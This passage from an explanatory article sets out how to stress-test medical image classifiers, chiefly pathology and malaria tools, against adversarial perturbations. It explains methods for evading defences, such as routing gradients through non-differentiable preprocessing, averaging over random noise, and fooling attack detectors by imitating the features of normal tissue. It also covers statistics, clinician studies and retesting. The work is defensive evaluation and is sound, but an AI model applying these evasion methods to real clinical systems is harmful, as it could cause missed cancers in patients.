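The product under test is the whole chain that processes the slide file: decompression, tile cutting, colour correction, the encoder, the aggregator, any attack detector and the final threshold. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking as much of this chain as possible in one computation, especially the preprocessing. Testing the encoder alone could make the product look weaker than it is if compression removes the perturbation, or stronger if the aggregator amplifies it.

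Some components have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds values, and a small change in the input usually leaves a rounded value unchanged. The usual solution is to run the real step when computing the output, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This works best if the step changes the image only slightly.

If a component adds random noise, as in the defence that Liu and colleagues tried on whole slides, the attacker averages the gradient over n random draws r₁ to rₙ:

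gradient ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( f(x, rᵢ), y )

An attack detector needs different treatment. Tramèr and colleagues found that an effective way past many detectors is to choose a real image x* from another class and imitate its internal features h:

minimise the distance between h(x + δ) and h(x*) over δ, subject to the usual pixel limit

For the lymph node tool, x* could be a tile of normal tissue, so the detector receives features close to those of a genuine image. An attack counts as successful only if the detector accepts the altered slide and the tool misses the cancer. The manufacturer also has to report how many unaltered slides the detector rejects.

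Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They broke all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. This shows that a developer's own adaptive test can be too weak, but it doesn't show how often defences fail, because the researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. Since no single attack would have worked on all of them, the researchers conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A fixed set of test images or a standard software package therefore can't replace testers who study the product, preferably ones who didn't build it.

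### Is the attack strong enough?

Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, show how much a result can depend on the attack. They trained a small transformer to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, then compressed it for portable devices by storing many of its weights as 8-bit integers. It classified about 98% of clean images correctly.

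| Attack on the compressed model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 68% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0% |
| Transfer from a small CNN | 81% |

A manufacturer that ran only the first or last of these attacks could have reported substantial robustness. The uncompressed model scored just 15% under FGSM, so compression looked like a defence. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become less useful to an attacker but the model is no more robust. That explanation is doubtful, because the procedure they list computes the gradients on the uncompressed model. The 20-step result is clear whether or not the explanation is right. The team attacked only images that the uncompressed model had classified correctly.

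The transfer result came from one source model, a CNN, although the target was a transformer. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a source model as similar to the target as possible and combining several sources. For a pathology product, this means trying every plausible public encoder and reporting the worst result. White-box attacks should do at least as well as transferred ones, and if they don't, the testers probably need to improve the white-box attacks.

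Several other checks reveal weak attacks:

| What should happen | What to suspect if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Many small steps do more damage than one large step | The step size or starting point is wrong |
| A larger budget causes more failures | The attack isn't using the extra budget |
| Doubling the number of steps changes little | The attack stopped too early |
| A very large budget reduces accuracy to guessing or below | The attack has a basic fault |
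| Attacks with gradients beat attacks that only query the model | The gradients are misleading |
| The attack beats random noise of the same size | The model is unstable, or the attack adds nothing |

Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on photographs with a budget of 8/255 generally need up to 100 or even 1,000 steps. The ten-step test of the adversarially trained HSAT encoder was short by that standard. Carlini and colleagues also warn against adding nearly identical attacks to a test. For example, BIM and PGD differ mainly in PGD's random starting point, so running both adds little.

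A robustness test should report the share of images on which at least one attack works, because different attacks can succeed on different images. Suppose one attack changes the model's answer on images 1 to 30 of 100, and another on images 21 to 50. Each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds on 50%.

For the noise control, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random patterns per image. A slide of 1,000 tiles would then need 10 million encoder runs, so this is practical only for single tiles or a few slides. Shuffling the attack's values among the pixels, as Bortsova and colleagues did, is a control that takes less computation.

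The testers should also save each attacked image in the product's normal clinical format and open it with the product's own software before recording the product's answer. If saving the file defeats the attack, they should include the saving step in the attack and try again before concluding that the product resists the attack.

### A large test that may not measure attacks

A robustness test should report how large and how visible an attack's changes to the image are, as well as how often the attack succeeds, because two attacks with equal success rates may differ greatly in how easily a clinician would notice them. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They tested four CNNs and three transformers on tissue tiles, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays, using seven attacks at five budgets. Each model served as source and target within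 its own family, which gave 3,500 combinations.

Their success rates are much harder to interpret. The team ran all seven models with weights trained on ImageNet and "without fine-tuning". An ImageNet classifier sorts images into 1,000 everyday categories, such as dog breeds, while the tissue collection has nine classes. The article doesn't explain how the team matched the models' outputs to the medical labels, and it gives no accuracy on clean images.

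There are at least three possibilities:

- The team compared ImageNet categories directly with the medical labels. Nearly every answer would then have been wrong before the attack.
- The software gave each model a new output layer with random weights. With nine equally common tissue classes, such a model would be wrong about 89% of the time without an attack.
- The team used each model's answer on the clean image as the correct label. The success rate would then count changes between everyday categories.

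None of these would measure diagnostic errors. The first two would also inflate the success rate, because Curl and colleagues define it as the share of inputs that a model misclassifies after the perturbation, including those it had already misclassified.

The results suggest that many answers were already wrong before the attack. As the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of transferred attacks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for CNNs and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. The six attacks that used a single source model ranged from one-step FGSM to far more complex methods, yet all transferred at almost the same rate (80.5% to 81.4%). Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of the size of the change, but a high error rate before the attack would produce the same pattern.

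The seventh attack combined several source models and reached a 92.3% success rate. The article describes it as using the gradients of every model in the family, which would include the target. If so, it wasn't a black-box attack, and its advantage over the other attacks isn't evidence about transfer. The code and data are available, so running the models on unaltered images would show how much of each success rate the attacks caused. Until that is done, the results from the 3,500 combinations are weak evidence about whether medical classifiers are robust.

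### How many extra errors are acceptable?

A fall in accuracy has to become a number of patients before anyone can judge it. At a fixed threshold, the calculation is:

extra missed cancers per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × share with cancer × (sensitivity on clean slides − sensitivity under attack)

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a tool finds. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients tested with the lymph node tool have cancer. At 95% sensitivity, the tool misses 10 of those cancers. If an attack cuts its sensitivity to 80%, the tool misses 40, and the 30 extra misses exceed the limit of 5 in the manufacturer's claim. If only 20 of every 1,000 patients had cancer, the same fall would cause 3 extra misses and the tool would pass, so a limit stated only in percentage points of sensitivity isn't enough.

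A robustness test has to use the decision threshold that clinics will use, fixed before the attack. It also has to set a separate limit on false alarms. In a group of 800 healthy patients, if the share whom the tool clears falls from 90% to 70%, 160 more patients receive a false alarm.

These figures assume that every patient's images are attacked. Real attacks would presumably be far rarer, but nobody knows how rare, so the limit should apply to patients whose images are attacked. The manufacturer can discuss the likelihood of an attack separately.

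#### What 300 slides can show

Suppose the testers attack 300 slides on which the tool had found cancer, and it still finds the cancer in every one. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The table converts such bounds into numbers of patients, using the 190 cancers that the tool normally finds per 1,000.

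| Failures in 300 slides | Upper bound on the failure rate | Upper bound on extra misses per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 5.7 |

With a limit of 5, the tool would pass with up to three failures. A bound of 0.1% would need about 3,000 slides without a failure.

Each slide must come from a different patient, because several slides from one patient aren't independent tests, and the patients must resemble those in the clinic. Only slides with cancer can be used to measure how often the tool misses cancer. If 100 of the 300 slides contained cancer and the tool missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 3%, and it wouldn't pass.

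More importantly, the bound applies only to the attack that the testers used. In the malaria test, the same compressed model kept 68% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another. Testing more images under the weaker attack would only have made the misleading 68% more precise. Statistics can account for the choice of slides, but confidence that no stronger attack exists has to come from how well the testers searched for one. A certificate could replace that search for image changes within its radius, but current certificates cover only very small changes.

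### Testing the clinician and the model together

Pathologists may catch some of the model's errors. If they overruled it in 60% of the 30 extra misses, 12 would remain, still more than the limit of 5. The manufacturer would have to measure the actual percentage, because no published study appears to have done so for errors caused by faint perturbations.

In a suitable study, pathologists would read the same cancer slides under three conditions: with no tool, with the tool's normal answer and with the wrong answer that an attack produced. Each pathologist would see each slide only once, and the condition would vary between pathologists. Reading without the tool is an essential control because pathologists miss some cancers anyway. The attacked cases should be rare and unannounced, since pathologists who expect tampering will probably check more carefully than they would in a clinic.

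The result would apply only to the workflow studied. A pathologist may correct most errors when reading every slide in full, but few when only glancing at slides marked as clear. If nobody looks at those slides, all 30 extra misses go uncorrected.

### When to test again

Many products may depend on the same encoder, which its developer or a manufacturer can change. For example, Filiot and colleagues turned Phikon-v2 into Phaet and another public encoder, Midnight-12k, into Mascaret. Retraining changes the weights that a white-box attack exploits, so a test result for an old version doesn't automatically apply to a new one. The method of adaptation may also matter, as Cui and colleagues found larger losses under ordinary image changes with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

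Testers have to compute the attack again for each new version of a model, rather than reuse the adversarial images saved from the last test. When Pulfer and colleagues fully retrained DINOv2, perturbations computed on the old weights did little damage, but a new attack on the new weights might succeed.

A new test also makes sense after a change in tile size, colour correction, compression, threshold or number format, or after adding a defence. One defence, robustness tokens, made Prov-GigaPath much easier to attack. After a small change, the manufacturer could first take the strongest attack from the last full test, recompute it on the new version, and repeat the whole test if the result is worse.

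A test can become outdated even if the product hasn't changed. For example, the publication of UTAP gave every manufacturer using an affected encoder a reason to retest. Encoder developers could prevent much duplicated work by publishing attack results with each release, but manufacturers would still have to test their own aggregator, threshold and file handling.

Between tests, a manufacturer can monitor failed signature checks, sudden changes in the share of positive results and cases in which clinicians overrule the tool. It should keep the exact image that the model received, because an investigator can't otherwise tell an attack from an ordinary error. A rare attack may leave these figures looking normal, so monitoring can't make up for a weak test before release.

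### Do worst-case tests divert effort from commoner failures?

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (2025) argues that adversarial images usually come from people who develop or validate models and are "not encountered in real clinical settings". Differences between hospitals, however, are a documented cause of errors in pathology encoders (*PANDA-PLUS-Bench*). A manufacturer with a limited budget could therefore reasonably spend most of it on slides from more hospitals and scanners.

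The objection is strongest against defences that make a model worse for ordinary patients. Hasan and colleagues imagine a defence that lowers a malaria model's accuracy on clean images from 98% to 92%. If c is the accuracy lost on clean images and g the accuracy gained under attack, the defence prevents more errors than it causes only when the share of attacked images exceeds:

c / (c + g)

Even if the defence raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 92%, the break-even share of attacked images would be 6/98, or about one in 16. For HSAT's brain tumour model, the patient-level results give a break-even point of about 15%. Attacks on that scale seem very unlikely. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker may choose the patients for whom an error does the most damage.

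Testing is worthwhile even though some defences lower a model's accuracy, because a manufacturer that finds a weakness can respond with signed image files or a full human review, which do not. A basic test can use a universal and transferable adversarial perturbation (UTAP), which takes minutes to compute. The main expense is the skilled work of adapting attacks to a particular product.

Worst-case tests can also find accidental failures that random tests miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a directed search might find it quickly. But a search can only find failures caused by the kinds of change it covers, so testing with attacks on pixel values can't replace testing on slides from another hospital.

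How much robustness testing a tool needs should depend on how its output is used. For a tool that only highlights areas on slides that a pathologist reads in full, a basic white-box test may be enough if the tool is also tested thoroughly on images from different hospitals and scanners. A tool that clears slides without human review, or whose output triggers a payment, needs the full adaptive test because an attacker has more to gain and errors may go unnoticed.
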